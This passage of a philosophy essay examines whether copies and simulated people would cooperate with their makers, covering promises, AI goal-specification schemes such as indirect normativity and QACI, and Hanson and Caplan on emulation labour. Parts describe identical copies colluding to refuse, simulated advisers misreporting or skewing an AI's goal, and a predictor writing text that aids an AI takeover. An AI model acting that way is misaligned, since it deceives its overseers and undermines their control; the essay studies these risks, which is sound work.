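A different bargain would preserve more of the symmetry. Suppose each woman has a task that costs her 3 and is worth 10 to the other. If both do their tasks, they get 7 each. If neither does, they get 0, and if only one does, she gets −3 and the other gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma made from the same numbers, and the firm's contract is one half of it. An evidential copy that knew it was the copy would still do its task if doing so raised the probability that the original would do hers by more than 0.3.

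Small differences between the women can eliminate this margin. Cooper and colleagues describe twins who get 3 each for cooperating and 2 each for defecting, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. One twin must choose on two separate occasions and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She also wavers. In one version of the case, she cooperates on each occasion with probability 5/6 if her sister is certain to cooperate, and 1/6 if her sister is certain to defect. The chance that she cooperates both times is then 25/36 or 1/36. Her sister's expected payoff is about 2.08 whether she cooperates or defects, so even a fairly close resemblance gives the sister no reason to prefer either. An original and her copy will soon differ in more than how much they waver, because one lives in a house and the other on a server.

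Copies resemble one another for longer than they resemble the original. If the firm starts twenty copies on identical servers and gives them identical orders, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other nineteen will choose. By Oesterheld's reasoning, each copy would then have a reason to be loyal to the others. This might help them divide the work, but it could equally help them refuse together without communicating.

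### Selfishness that moves to the copy

The updateless advice requires the copy to judge by the interests the cryptographer had before the scan, which included half a stake in the original's future. Wei Dai gives an example in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?* An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the two resulting people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the 2 units, since he may turn out to be either person. But if he becomes the chooser and is still an egoist, he will take the 1 unit for himself. So before the copying he has a selfish reason to turn himself into some other kind of agent.

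Wei Dai considers how a selfish mind might work. Its values could contain a fixed, detailed description of one person, and it would then keep favouring that person whatever it learned. People aren't born with such a description in their brains, so human selfishness more likely attaches to whoever is having the experiences, or narrows as a person learns which individual she is. A copy of a mind like that starts to favour itself almost as soon as it wakes. For the promise to hold, the cryptographer would have to change what her selfishness refers to before the scan, and even a sincere resolution may not do that.

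She may also be wrong about how she will feel as a copy. *your clone wants to kill you because you assumed too much* suggests that people picture their clones as idealised versions of themselves, who would gladly make sacrifices for the greater good. It draws on a fantasy novel, *Mother of Learning*, in which a mage makes temporary duplicates of himself. The duplicates feel differently about being dismissed at will once it can happen to them. In the essay's more modest real example, the writer expected to hate managing people but enjoyed it. If someone can be that wrong about an ordinary job, a promise about life as a copy rests on a poor forecast, though the copy might also find the work more absorbing than she expected.

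### Gauthier's case for keeping the bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to show that self-interest itself gives people a reason to keep agreements. He compares two kinds of person. A straightforward maximiser does whatever will benefit her most at the time, so she breaks an agreement when breaking it benefits her more. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with others who will keep them too, as long as she expects to do better if everyone keeps them than if nobody does. People judge one another's characters imperfectly but better than chance, so the constrained maximiser gets offers that the straightforward one doesn't. If people are good enough at judging, she does better over her life. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and to act as one when the time comes to keep an agreement.

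The firm in the example relies on this kind of guess. If it can tell who will keep their promise and who will break it, it pays the fee only to those who will keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it must also be rational to behave predictably as if you had, since you get the benefit without the trouble and expense of binding yourself. They also criticize causal decision theory because, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it in future dilemmas if they can.

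Critics of Gauthier deny that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it must be rational to act on it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes an armed robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that his raving afterwards is rational. By the same reasoning, the cryptographer may be wise to become someone whose copy will work, but the copy may still be foolish to do the work. Some causal decision theorists accept that this kind of inconsistency over time can be rational, and Yudkowsky and Soares name James Joyce as one of them.

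*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes to settle the dispute over updateless decision theories by renaming them "commitment theory". Everybody agrees that you should bind yourself in advance if you can. On this reading, the theories describe what to commit to and don't compete with a theory of what to do when nothing binds you. That would suit the firm before the scan, when the commitment is still to be made. But the copy would still have to decide whether to cooperate, since it can see that no device is stopping it from refusing.

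Gauthier's own conditions are a bigger problem for the firm than Parfit's robber is. A constrained maximiser keeps only those agreements that leave her better off than no agreement would. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier applied a similar test at the time of performance, under which you should carry out an assurance if you are still better off than if you had never given it. The traveller in the city passes because she would be dead without her assurance. The copy fails because its score is −3 and would have been 0 without the promise. The firm can make it pass only by adding the original's 10 to the copy's −3, as though one person were getting both. That fairly described the cryptographer's prospects the day before the scan, but no one has those prospects by the time the work is due.

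### Whether her consent can bind the copy

Whether it would be wrong for the copy to refuse to work depends on whether it has promised anything. This is separate from whether refusing would be rational. The copy might wrong nobody by refusing, even if the updateless theorists are right that working is rational. And if refusing is rational, as a causal theorist says, it might still be shabby, like leaving the driver unpaid.

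Brendan de Kenessey argues that to promise someone something is to propose, in a particular way, that the two of you jointly decide that you will do it. The proposal is about your own actions. On this account, if the copy is a different person, the cryptographer could not promise the firm the copy's labour, just as a mother could not promise her grown son's. The cryptographer could promise only to encourage the copy to work.

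The firm will say that the comparison with a son is unfair because the copy remembers agreeing. If psychological continuity is what matters, as Parfit thinks, then on waking the copy is as closely connected to the woman who signed as the original is. A person is still bound by her promises after a night's sleep, so the copy should be bound by this one, just as the original would be.

I think this is the firm's best argument, but it proves more than the firm wants.

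If the copy inherits the cryptographer's promises because it continues her life, it has an equally good claim to her savings and her house. If the original keeps all of this but holds the copy to the contract, the copy gets an obligation and none of the property. The two could agree on how to divide both the property and the obligations, as partners do when they close a business, but then the copy would need a say in the division.

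The firm could instead argue that the cryptographer accepted a risk of waking as the copy, and that the copy should accept the loss as someone who lost a bet would. But a scan always produces one original and one copy, and luck didn't decide which of them would do the job. The average of 3.5 can also hide how many people lose. Suppose the firm runs 99 copies on the same terms and pays the original for each. She gets 990, and each copy loses 3. Someone with an equal chance of waking as any of the hundred women now gets 6.93 on average, nearly twice as much as before, but has a 99% chance of waking as one who loses. Drawing lots after the scan would be fairer, if the original were willing to do the job herself when she lost. One commenter on the clone essay, who has thought at length about how to divide tasks fairly with a clone, would make all such decisions jointly.

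Medicine has some experience with consent that people give on behalf of their later selves. In an advance directive, a patient states what treatment she wants if she becomes unable to decide. The hard cases involve dementia. A woman who dreaded the disease may have refused treatment in advance, yet seem quite happy once she has it. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that her earlier wishes should prevail, because she formed them when she could still judge her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that doctors should consider the interests of the patient in front of them. A directive takes effect only when the patient can't decide for herself, and she can revoke it until then. Even Dworkin's argument therefore doesn't help the firm, because the copy wakes up just as competent as the person who signed.

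In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to override objections she expects to make later. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still sail home, and to ignore him if he begged to be released. A person with bipolar disorder may likewise ask her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time. This is defensible because the illness will distort her judgement and she herself will benefit when it passes. Neither reason applies to the copy. It refuses because its circumstances really have changed, and the benefit goes to the original.

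Parfit's example of a nineteenth-century Russian gives the firm a stronger argument. A young nobleman will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the older man as someone else, who can't release her from her promise. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel still bound by her promise to the young man she married.

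The cryptographer might likewise ask the firm to hold her copy to the promise whatever it says later. But the Russian's wife is keeping her own promise, and the young man gave up land that he was due to inherit himself. If the older man is someone else, the young man's authority over him looks weaker. He can give away an inheritance, but it would be much harder to justify his signing the older man up for ten years of labour. The story also suggests that a copy's promise could become less binding over time. If the copy runs fast enough to live through a century on the server, and its character changes a great deal, it will have less in common with the woman who signed than the landowner had with the young idealist.

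John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, although he usually opposed interfering with people's choices about their own lives. He reasoned that we respect such choices because we value a person's liberty, and the seller gives up all later use of his. The cryptographer's contract may be worse, since Mill's seller becomes the slave himself. If the copy can't leave the server, earn anything or stop, its position differs from that of Mill's slave only in the length of the job.

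If the job is only an afternoon's work, a copy that remembers agreeing to it, and shares the original's view of people who break their word, may well feel bound and do it. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal service should never bind anyone beyond a limited time, and he doubts that any contract, except one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. A firm that followed this advice would set a short term and let the copy stop. It would then rely on the copy's willingness to continue, much as it does with its other staff.

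## Simulated people created to solve a problem

The cryptographer's copy had a reason to refuse the firm's job because it gained nothing from the work. A maker could avoid this problem by choosing a job the copy already wants done. If the cryptographer wants malaria to end, and her copy has a good chance of ending it, the maker doesn't need a promise from her. Several AI safety proposals rely on a shared purpose of this kind. In these proposals, the makers give a simulated person a problem they can't solve themselves, usually what a very powerful AI should aim for, and expect her to work on it because she cares about the outcome.

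### A goal defined by a person's answer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published an early, detailed version of this idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what is valuable instead of telling it what is. Christiano defines the AI's goal as whatever a particular person would settle on after thinking for as long as she needed, with the best tools imaginable. The construction has four steps.

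1. Researchers collect detailed data about a real person's brain. As *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains, they then specify a virtual person as the simplest system that would match the data. Call this person H.
2. They define T, an idealised computer with no limit on speed or memory. A formal description of an ordinary programming language, running with unlimited memory, would be enough.
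3. They define U as the number between 0 and 1 that H would output after using T for as long as she liked.
4. They build an AI whose only goal is to make U as large as possible.

The AI can raise U, even though H outputs it, because H can use T to write a program that models the outside world, including the AI, and grades what the AI does there. U will then be high if the AI acts as she would want and low if it doesn't. H therefore sets the AI's goal when she chooses how to calculate U.

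No real computer could run this process to the end, but the AI can reason about the result without doing so. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate that number closely without listing the primes. Similarly, the AI could predict that H would give a low grade to a world full of torture, and avoid torturing people long before it knew U more exactly. Christiano argued that if we can draw such conclusions about H, an AI as intelligent as we are can too.

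A reader objected that we can guess H's opinion of torture only because we already know what people are like. If the definition contained a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the original, we would still expect H to condemn torture, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't work this out. Christiano's essay suggests that an AI that can't do such reasoning itself could borrow people's understanding of one another, or ask them. But to borrow that understanding, the AI would first need a usable model of a human being, which the reader thought implausible with the computing power it was likely to have at first. The reader also thought asking wouldn't help, since we don't know how to define torture for a machine.

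The AI only reasons about H, so she may never exist. Her willingness to help still matters, because if she would give a spiteful answer, the AI has a spiteful goal. The AI might also end up running her, perhaps many times, to predict her answer more exactly. If emulations are conscious, her living conditions would then matter for her own sake.

Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He explained that people working under threat of catastrophe could leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". One critic compared this to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon devoted to the problem.

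### Why she would do the work

The designers can choose whose brain to record, and would presumably choose someone who badly wants the future to go well. H would wake up wanting the same thing. She wouldn't need to be fond of her original or grateful to her makers to cooperate, because she would already want an answer to the question they gave her.

One reader described the arrangement as a trade. The AI cares only about the number that H outputs, and it can change the outside world. H cares a great deal about that world but can't affect it directly, so she can use the number to reward the AI for improving it, and both get what they want. She has a much stronger reason to work than the firm's copy had, because she gains by her own standards whenever the outside world improves, while the copy would lose 3 so that another woman could have 10.

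H would lack some things that usually keep people at such work. Another reader worried that the AI might find ways to influence H so that she chose a goal that was easy to achieve. A third answered that nothing from outside should enter her world. That would protect her from manipulation, but she would be working for people she could never contact, and she couldn't find out whether they were still alive. People sometimes act for the sake of results they will never see, as when they leave money to a hospital in their wills, but they don't usually work toward such results alone for centuries.

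Sharing her makers' purpose also doesn't make her obedient. They gave her the problem because they didn't know the answer, so they can't reject hers just because it surprises them. Suppose they work for a government, and she concludes after long thought that no government should control a powerful AI. She would still be working toward their aim of a good future, but they might not consider that cooperation.

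The simulated people may not fully share their makers' purpose in the first place. One reader asked what would happen if our real values turned out to have a large selfish component. The reader suggested that the simulated people would eventually realise this and direct the AI to value them instead of the biological humans outside. This is the problem of indexical values again, since H's wish to be safe and happy now refers to H.

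How much damage this does depends on how selfish H is. An AI that controlled a whole world's resources could probably give her everything she wanted for herself and still have almost all of them left for everybody else. If she cared even moderately about other people, she would have little reason to take more. It is more worrying if she wants things for a very large number of simulated people, since they could use up any amount of computing power. Another reader feared that if simulated people count equally and outnumber the rest of us, the AI might neglect us entirely.

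### The kidnapping objection

When Christiano announced the essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, one reader disputed the assumption that H would stay willing to cooperate. The essay opens with an informal example in which a person thinks for 100 years. The reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. The reader said Christiano might become quite resentful, might develop a mental illness after the first ten years, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. The reader argued that a simulated copy of his brain would feel exactly the same.

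The reader also considered remedies. The designers couldn't just cut out whatever parts of the brain produce resentment and boredom. They could entertain the prisoner, but he might then ignore the problem, or the entertainment might change his values. If they planned to end the simulation as soon as he found the answer, he might think mostly about his approaching death.

Christiano replied that the example was "not quite right", because H would have unlimited computing power. She would probably begin by building herself an extremely pleasant place to work and creating a community to work alongside her. The community could include emulations of herself or of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

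This answers part of the objection. H would be far more comfortable than the man in the box, and she would have company. Her question also matters more than Brad's. Spending a lifetime on a question with an obvious answer is insulting, but many people would gladly spend one on making the future go well. If the cryptographer were H, a wrong answer could ruin her daughter's life along with everyone else's, so she would have a strong reason not to give one out of spite.

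But comfort doesn't remove every cause of resentment. H remembers a home and family she can't go back to. A simulated daughter would be a different child, or at best a copy of the girl she misses. And if H did want revenge, she could get it without harming her daughter. She is choosing a goal for an extremely powerful AI, so she could ask for a wonderful future for everybody except the people who put her there. Christiano and the critic were both guessing, based only on a general knowledge of people.

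Once H creates companions, she is a maker herself and needs their cooperation. They didn't agree to the project and may not share her purpose. Another reader thought the task far too hard for one person, because H would have to organise a productive society and keep everyone's values, including her own, from changing. If she filled the community with copies of herself, they would at least start with the same purpose, though they might not enjoy each other's company.

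A decent person might also refuse to create some of these companions. To reconstruct people from simulations of worlds like Earth, H might have to simulate a great many worlds, some of which would contain terrible suffering. A reader pointed out that no moral human would do this. We might not mind, because the process is hypothetical for us, but H would be inside it. She was chosen for her conscience, which in this case would stop her from using one of the methods Christiano suggested.

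### Finding out that she is hypothetical

Christiano made a more important concession in the same reply. Someone who finds herself in a room with an infinitely powerful computer will soon realise that she is in a hypothetical situation, because no such computer exists. Christiano wrote that if this happened to him, his views about the moral importance of people in hypotheticals would change.

The joke describes a real obstacle. Before the researchers record her brain, the cryptographer may believe that hypothetical people don't matter, because nothing happens to them. As H, she seems to herself to be thinking and feeling, so she may reasonably conclude that she was wrong. She might then decide that the best thing an AI could do is to make hypothetical people real, starting with herself and her community. She might decide this without selfishness or spite, by taking her new situation as evidence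 about ethics. Her makers would have to decide whether she had learned something they couldn't see from outside or had begun to favour people like herself. Asking her wouldn't settle this, since she would give the first explanation in either case.

Christiano later revised the proposal so that the AI would predict the judgements of people living in the real world under the protection of their AI. Ideally, these people could not tell that they were part of a prediction, and would not infer from their surroundings that they were among the humans responsible for choosing the AI's goal. They would only say what they wanted for their own future, much as they would when giving their AI its next instruction.

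This removes the strange surroundings, but Christiano described another reason such people might not be candid. Suppose someone in one of these predicted futures realises that the AI made a serious mistake long ago. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different future and she won't exist, so she may prefer to say that she is happy with how things went. She understands her makers' purpose and may even share it, but she has more to lose than they do.

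### Distraction

A person with unlimited computing power might also never do the job. The critic who raised the kidnapping example thought H would have tremendous incentives to put it off indefinitely. She might start innocently, by deciding that she would like an attractive companion, and "things get worse from there". Eventually she might use the computer to stimulate her own sense of pleasure directly, a practice known as wireheading.

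Delay alone would do no harm. The AI is only predicting what H would eventually output, so nobody outside is waiting for her. She could spend a thousand years on holiday before starting work, and her answer would be just as useful if she still cared about the question. But people often get important things done because time is running out, and H would know that she has no deadline. The danger is that she never returns to the task, or that her values change over a very long subjective life and she returns wanting something else.

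The same critic noted that H has to build her surroundings from nothing, so her first decisions will affect all the later ones, and building a world might change her character. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a similar point about her makers' decisions. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which seems a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but our ability to suffer, including from hunger, is also part of what makes us sympathise with others. The author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so H may need legs and a couch. Each of these decisions could affect the final answer, and each is partly a decision about ethics, though it may look like engineering to the designers.

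### One day at a time

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), also defines an AI's goal by what a person would answer, but the person gets about a day. In Leake's example, a user called Cindy knows how the whole scheme works. A program creates a large file of random data, called the question, and shows it to her. She sends a file back at the end of the day, and the AI starts running only after that. Its goal depends on what Cindy would have sent back if the first file had instead contained a question about what the AI's utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) should be.

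Leake and Persson have written out the mathematics. The AI searches possible descriptions of the physical universe for the question file, replaces the file with another of exactly the same length, and then looks for Cindy's answer in the future of the altered world. It recognises the answer by a long code calculated from the question and answer together. In their version, Cindy's answer is a way of scoring the AI's possible actions rather than a utility function over whole outcomes. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests that she could also handle other hard problems, such as deciding which decision theory the AI should use.

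Cindy isn't expected to solve all this in a day. Her answer can be a formula that includes the result of asking another question, and that question can contain her notes. The AI then has to work out what Cindy would have done if she had begun the same day with those notes. That Cindy can make some progress and pass the problem on, for as many rounds as necessary. Each later Cindy can read the earlier notes but doesn't remember writing them.

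The shorter span removes much of the kidnapping objection. Cindy spends the day in her own room, in her own body, doing something she agreed to do. One working day almost certainly won't make her ill, though ten years of isolation might. She is also less likely to become resentful, for the same reason the cryptographer's copy might willingly do an afternoon's work. Her makers don't have to design a world for her or decide whether she should feel hunger.

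She is also less likely to be distracted. During the day she has only ordinary computers, so she can't build herself a paradise, and she has to finish by the evening. But each Cindy could still procrastinate by tidying the notes and leaving the hardest part to the next one, so a thousand Cindys might work without any of them attempting it.

Despite the short span, Cindy can discover that she is hypothetical as soon as she opens the question file. The real file is random, so if she finds a readable sentence, she can be nearly certain that she isn't the real Cindy. She will have known for some time that this could happen, and she may have decided that she wouldn't mind. But she may change her mind once it does, as the mage's duplicates did in *Mother of Learning*. She could easily spend part of her only day thinking about its end that evening.

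A reader asked Leake where all the Cindys would go when the AI had finished with them. Leake answered that their makers could store them and let them live in the good future they had helped to create. Since the process is deterministic, the AI could also recompute them later. Leake added that if the user were Leake, the "local deaths" would probably be acceptable anyway, because they would matter little compared with a better chance of saving the world. A Cindy without such an unusually strong commitment to the purpose would still have an instrumental reason to do good work if she believed the promise of a later life.

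Long chains also give accidents more chances to happen. In one round Cindy might go for a walk and be hit by a truck, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send nonsense to the AI. Leake proposes asking 1,000 Cindys slightly different versions of each question and ignoring missing or garbled replies. This should work for accidents, which would mostly affect a few Cindys at a time, but it would work less well if Cindy decided to refuse. The 1,000 Cindys have the same memories and read almost the same message, so if one refuses, many of the others probably will too. Leake also accepts that a strange idea could spread through the notes from one Cindy to the next, but answers only that this seems unlikely.

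### Simulating a researcher or predicting her writing

Since language models already imitate how people write, a laboratory might try to get the same help from a model without copying anyone's brain. The alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses simulating alignment researchers and having them solve the alignment problem. He calls this the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas" because simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have done, and they might work faster. But he considers two versions of the idea radically different. In the ideal version, uploaded researchers work for a long time in a stable environment that suits research. In the version people usually have in mind, someone trains a model to predict text and asks it for, say, one of Wentworth's posts from the year 2050.

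Such a model predicts what text will appear in the real world. A poor predictor repeats what Wentworth has already written, while a very good one may predict that an AI will have taken over by 2050 and that anything published under his name will be written by that AI. It would then produce text designed to help the AI take over. The uploaded researchers don't have this problem, because no AI is taking over the world they live in.

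A prompt can't easily create that safer world, because it supplies the start of a text and the model predicts what would probably follow. Wentworth argues that to get predictions about a different world, someone would have to change the model's internal workings. Researchers had begun to do this when he wrote, but he didn't think their methods were reliable enough for anything so complicated.

Even then, the most likely version of the requested world might be useless. Suppose the model gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding an AI takeover. If the prompt rules out a takeover, the model will predict whatever most probably prevented one, which may be a nuclear war or an asteroid. Hardly any of these futures contain a researcher working quietly for decades. The designers would have to describe her surroundings in detail, whereas the makers of an emulation would provide them.

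Like any behavioural replica, the predictor also leaves out how the researcher would react to being in this situation. Wentworth's published posts don't record how he would behave if he woke on a server and learned that his only job was to write more. An emulation of him would have to decide whether to help, and its makers would find out what it decided, whereas a model trained on the posts can keep producing helpful ones without anyone making that decision. The model is easier to use because a pure predictor of his posts has no grievance, but its helpful posts are no evidence that an emulation would help.

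Wentworth would still use a predictor in an emergency. If models suddenly reached human-level intelligence and nobody could delay their release, he would have the model predict research from the near future, and he would read that before requesting research from further ahead. A reader suggested a safer method that resembles Leake's chain of Cindys. The model would predict the same short period repeatedly, and each time the predicted researcher would wake with a written record of all her earlier work but no memory of it. The model could occasionally query the real researcher to check its predictions. The laboratory would still depend on a living person for those checks, and she could stop answering.

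## Working for pay or under threat

Most jobs, such as checking invoices or maintaining software, are less appealing than ending malaria, and few copies would do them unasked. An employer can offer a copy something it wants or threaten it with something it fears. Either gives the copy an instrumental reason to comply, even if it likes no one and doesn't share the employer's aims. Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, both economists at George Mason University, disagree about which method employers would use. Hanson expects most emulations to work for wages, while Caplan expects most to be slaves. No one has yet emulated a human mind, so both argue from economic theory and the behaviour of human workers.

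### Wages when workers can be copied

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations are cheap to make and applies standard economics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cryptographer's copy costs 100 a day to run and earns 300. Anyone who can start a second copy can rent a computer for 100 and offer the same work for 250. A third copy undercuts the second, and so on until the wage is only a little above 100. It can't stay below 100, because the copies couldn't pay for their hardware. Human workers can't compete at such wages, so in Hanson's scenario they all retire, mostly on their investments.

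Skill doesn't protect a copy's wage, because a brilliant cryptographer is as easy to copy as a poor one. In a passage Caplan quotes from the book, Hanson observes that firms now hire few lawyers compared with janitors because lawyers cost more, and that emulations in a similar position would hire more. He also names two assumptions behind the fall in wages: enough emulations are willing to copy themselves, and they haven't organised to avoid competing with one another.

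Hanson isn't consistent about how far wages would fall. His chapter summary puts almost all of them within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, once makers have scanned 1,000 competing workers and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust them. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says wages would barely cover the cost of existing. In a 2016 review titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor wonders whether Hanson means 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thinks he hints at 50%. How far wages exceed subsistence makes a large difference to whether slavery would be profitable.

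Employers can copy anyone who agrees to it, so they will copy the best workers. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original. He compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They would tend to be conscientious, agreeable and calm, and might work 12 hours a day, as they experience time. People like this work hard without threats. They also need the money, because an emulation that earns nothing can't pay for its computer.

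Running out of money is more serious for an emulation than for most people who quit a job today. Hanson argues that an emulation can slow down, since running costs are roughly proportional to speed. At a hundredth of the speed, a dollar still buys the same number of subjective hours, but the emulation's investments have a hundred times as long to grow during each one, and Hanson expects the economy to double every month. An emulation with a little capital could therefore retire comfortably, while one without any would have to work or stop running.

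Wages also explain less of the work than they seem to. Hanson expects most of it to be done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of the workday and end or retire by its close, often after a single task. A spur has no time to spend what it earns, so it is in much the same position as the copy whose original collected the fee. Hanson thinks spurs would work anyway because emulations would regard the end of a spur as forgetting an afternoon's work, not as death, and would trust their clans more than we trust our families. Competition would favour people who think this way, because spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. On this account, a spur works because of its beliefs about identity or its loyalty to the clan that gets the money. If it had neither motive, the employer could offer it a slow retirement instead, which would be payment in the ordinary sense.

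Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, in a talk also called *The Age of EM*, but this assumption now looks wrong because AI has advanced very quickly and human emulations are probably still decades away. If ordinary software can do the cryptographer's job for less than it costs to run her copy, nobody will pay the copy enough to live on or have much reason to force it to work. Hanson's and Caplan's arguments would then apply only to work that somebody particularly wants a human mind to do.

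### Caplan's argument for slavery

In June 2016 Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, whom he described as humble workaholics with little life outside their jobs. In July he set out the full argument in five steps.

1. Most people won't see emulations as human, and neither will their legal systems. Caplan thinks we feel little sympathy for non-humans because empathy evolved mainly to help human beings cooperate with each other.
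2. At first, human makers will control whose brains they copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. If neither law nor conscience restrains them, they will do whatever benefits them, and slavery will be one of the options.
3. Apart from law and conscience, an owner has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that he doesn't know exactly what they can do. This is especially true if he can choose workers with docile personalities.
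4. Copying tells him what they can do. He starts a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives to excel, and sees what they achieve. Then he orders every later copy to do as well or suffer horrible pain.
5. Human control won't weaken later. As the economy grows, treating emulations kindly will cost more and more, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

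An example in Caplan's *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* illustrates the third step. An owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile would have to kill 90% of his slaves. An owner who doesn't know what each person can do will punish many who are already doing their best, so he does better with lower quotas and some rewards. If he knows exactly what a worker can do, he can demand that much and will rarely have to carry out the threat.

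Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them, which is why slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers". He concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He doubts that they would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers.

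His evidence for the first step is weak. He predicts that people would treat emulations much as they treat video game characters, and he points to episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as someone turns out to be a machine. A reader replied with a short story in which the human character feels terrible guilt for hurting a robot, and asked whether people would really be harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and write to their local representatives. The episodes and the short story are fiction, so they are little help in predicting how people would behave.

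Hanson has a better objection in *Caplan Debate Status*. He expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or die against their will, and successful people at the peak of their careers won't volunteer for slavery. This protects the first generation, but attitudes could change afterwards. Hanson concedes that if the law ever allowed slavery, the owner of one productive slave could fill a whole industry with copies. Hanson himself seems sympathetic, judging by the title of his September 2026 post, *Don't Other AIs*, but Caplan's first step is a prediction about what most people will feel.

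### Work that force can extract

Hanson read the literature on slavery after Caplan told him to. In *The Future of Slavery*, he describes control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate rights, which owners used in different ways. Owners controlled almost everything that galley rowers, silver miners and cotton pickers did, and used pain to make them do it. Domestic slaves and slaves with complex jobs more often decided the details of their work and kept some of what they earned, and a few eventually bought their freedom. In the cities of the American South, many slaves paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of their income. Other owners sold slaves their freedom, often on credit.

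Caplan argues that owners gave some slaves so much freedom because people feel for the servants they see every day, and because owners couldn't tell how much an artisan was capable of. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, by the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea (1984), instead explains it by the type of work. In effort-intensive work, output depends mainly on how hard the worker pushes. An overseer can see that from a distance, and fear makes people push harder. Care-intensive work depends on attention and good judgement, and a careless or resentful worker can do expensive damage that an overseer doesn't notice until much later. Fear may also make this work worse. Fenoaltea cites research suggesting that anger raises arousal, which helps with physical tasks but not with mental ones.

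The records he cites fit this fairly well. At the colonial silver mines of Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the Colombian Chocó, recovering metal from loose deposits took care, and slaves gained their freedom unusually often. Fenoaltea also estimates how much property a slave could ruin. On a cotton plantation, this was about $200 worth of animals, buildings and equipment, a quarter of the price of an average slave. In a Roman vineyard, one slave could tend vines and other improvements that had cost about five times his own price. The cryptographer's copy could do far more damage than either, because a bank might rely on a cipher with a flaw the copy had kept quiet about.

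An owner can compare the two systems with a simple sum. Let W be the daily wage of a free emulation, which pays for its own hardware, and R the cost of that hardware. Let ΔY be the change in the value of a day's output when threats replace wages, and S the extra cost of supervision and punishment. Slavery pays when

(W − R) + ΔY > S.

The following numbers are invented, with R set at 100.

| Work and free wage | Wage saved (W − R) | Change in output (ΔY) | Extra supervision (S) | Owner's gain |
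|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices, wage 110 | 10 | +5 | 4 | +11 |
| Reviewing ciphers, wage 110 | 10 | −10 | 15 | −15 |
| Checking invoices, wage 101 | 1 | +5 | 4 | +2 |
| Reviewing ciphers, wage 101 | 1 | −10 | 15 | −24 |
| Reviewing ciphers, wage 101, if Caplan is right about test copies | 1 | +5 | 1 | +5 |

The first four rows show Fenoaltea's distinction. Force is profitable for the invoices, where mistakes are easy to spot, but loses money on the ciphers. Hanson expects most of the jobs emulations do to be complex, like the cipher work, though he allows that full control might be more efficient in some parts of so large an economy.

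Hanson's other argument is that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Fenoaltea agrees that owning people is pointless if they produce no more than their keep. One of Hanson's readers calculated that if wages were 0.1% above subsistence, monitoring that cost another 0.1% would cancel the gain. But this depends on wages being at the bottom of Hanson's range. If wages were four times the running cost, an owner would save 300 a day on each slave. Even if the loss of output on the ciphers rose from 10 to 40, slavery would leave the owner 245 better off.

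Low wages also have no effect on ΔY. If threats make emulations produce more, as in the last row, slavery can be profitable even if free workers earn very little. So the dispute is mostly about whether fear raises or lowers the output of skilled workers, and how much it costs to watch them.

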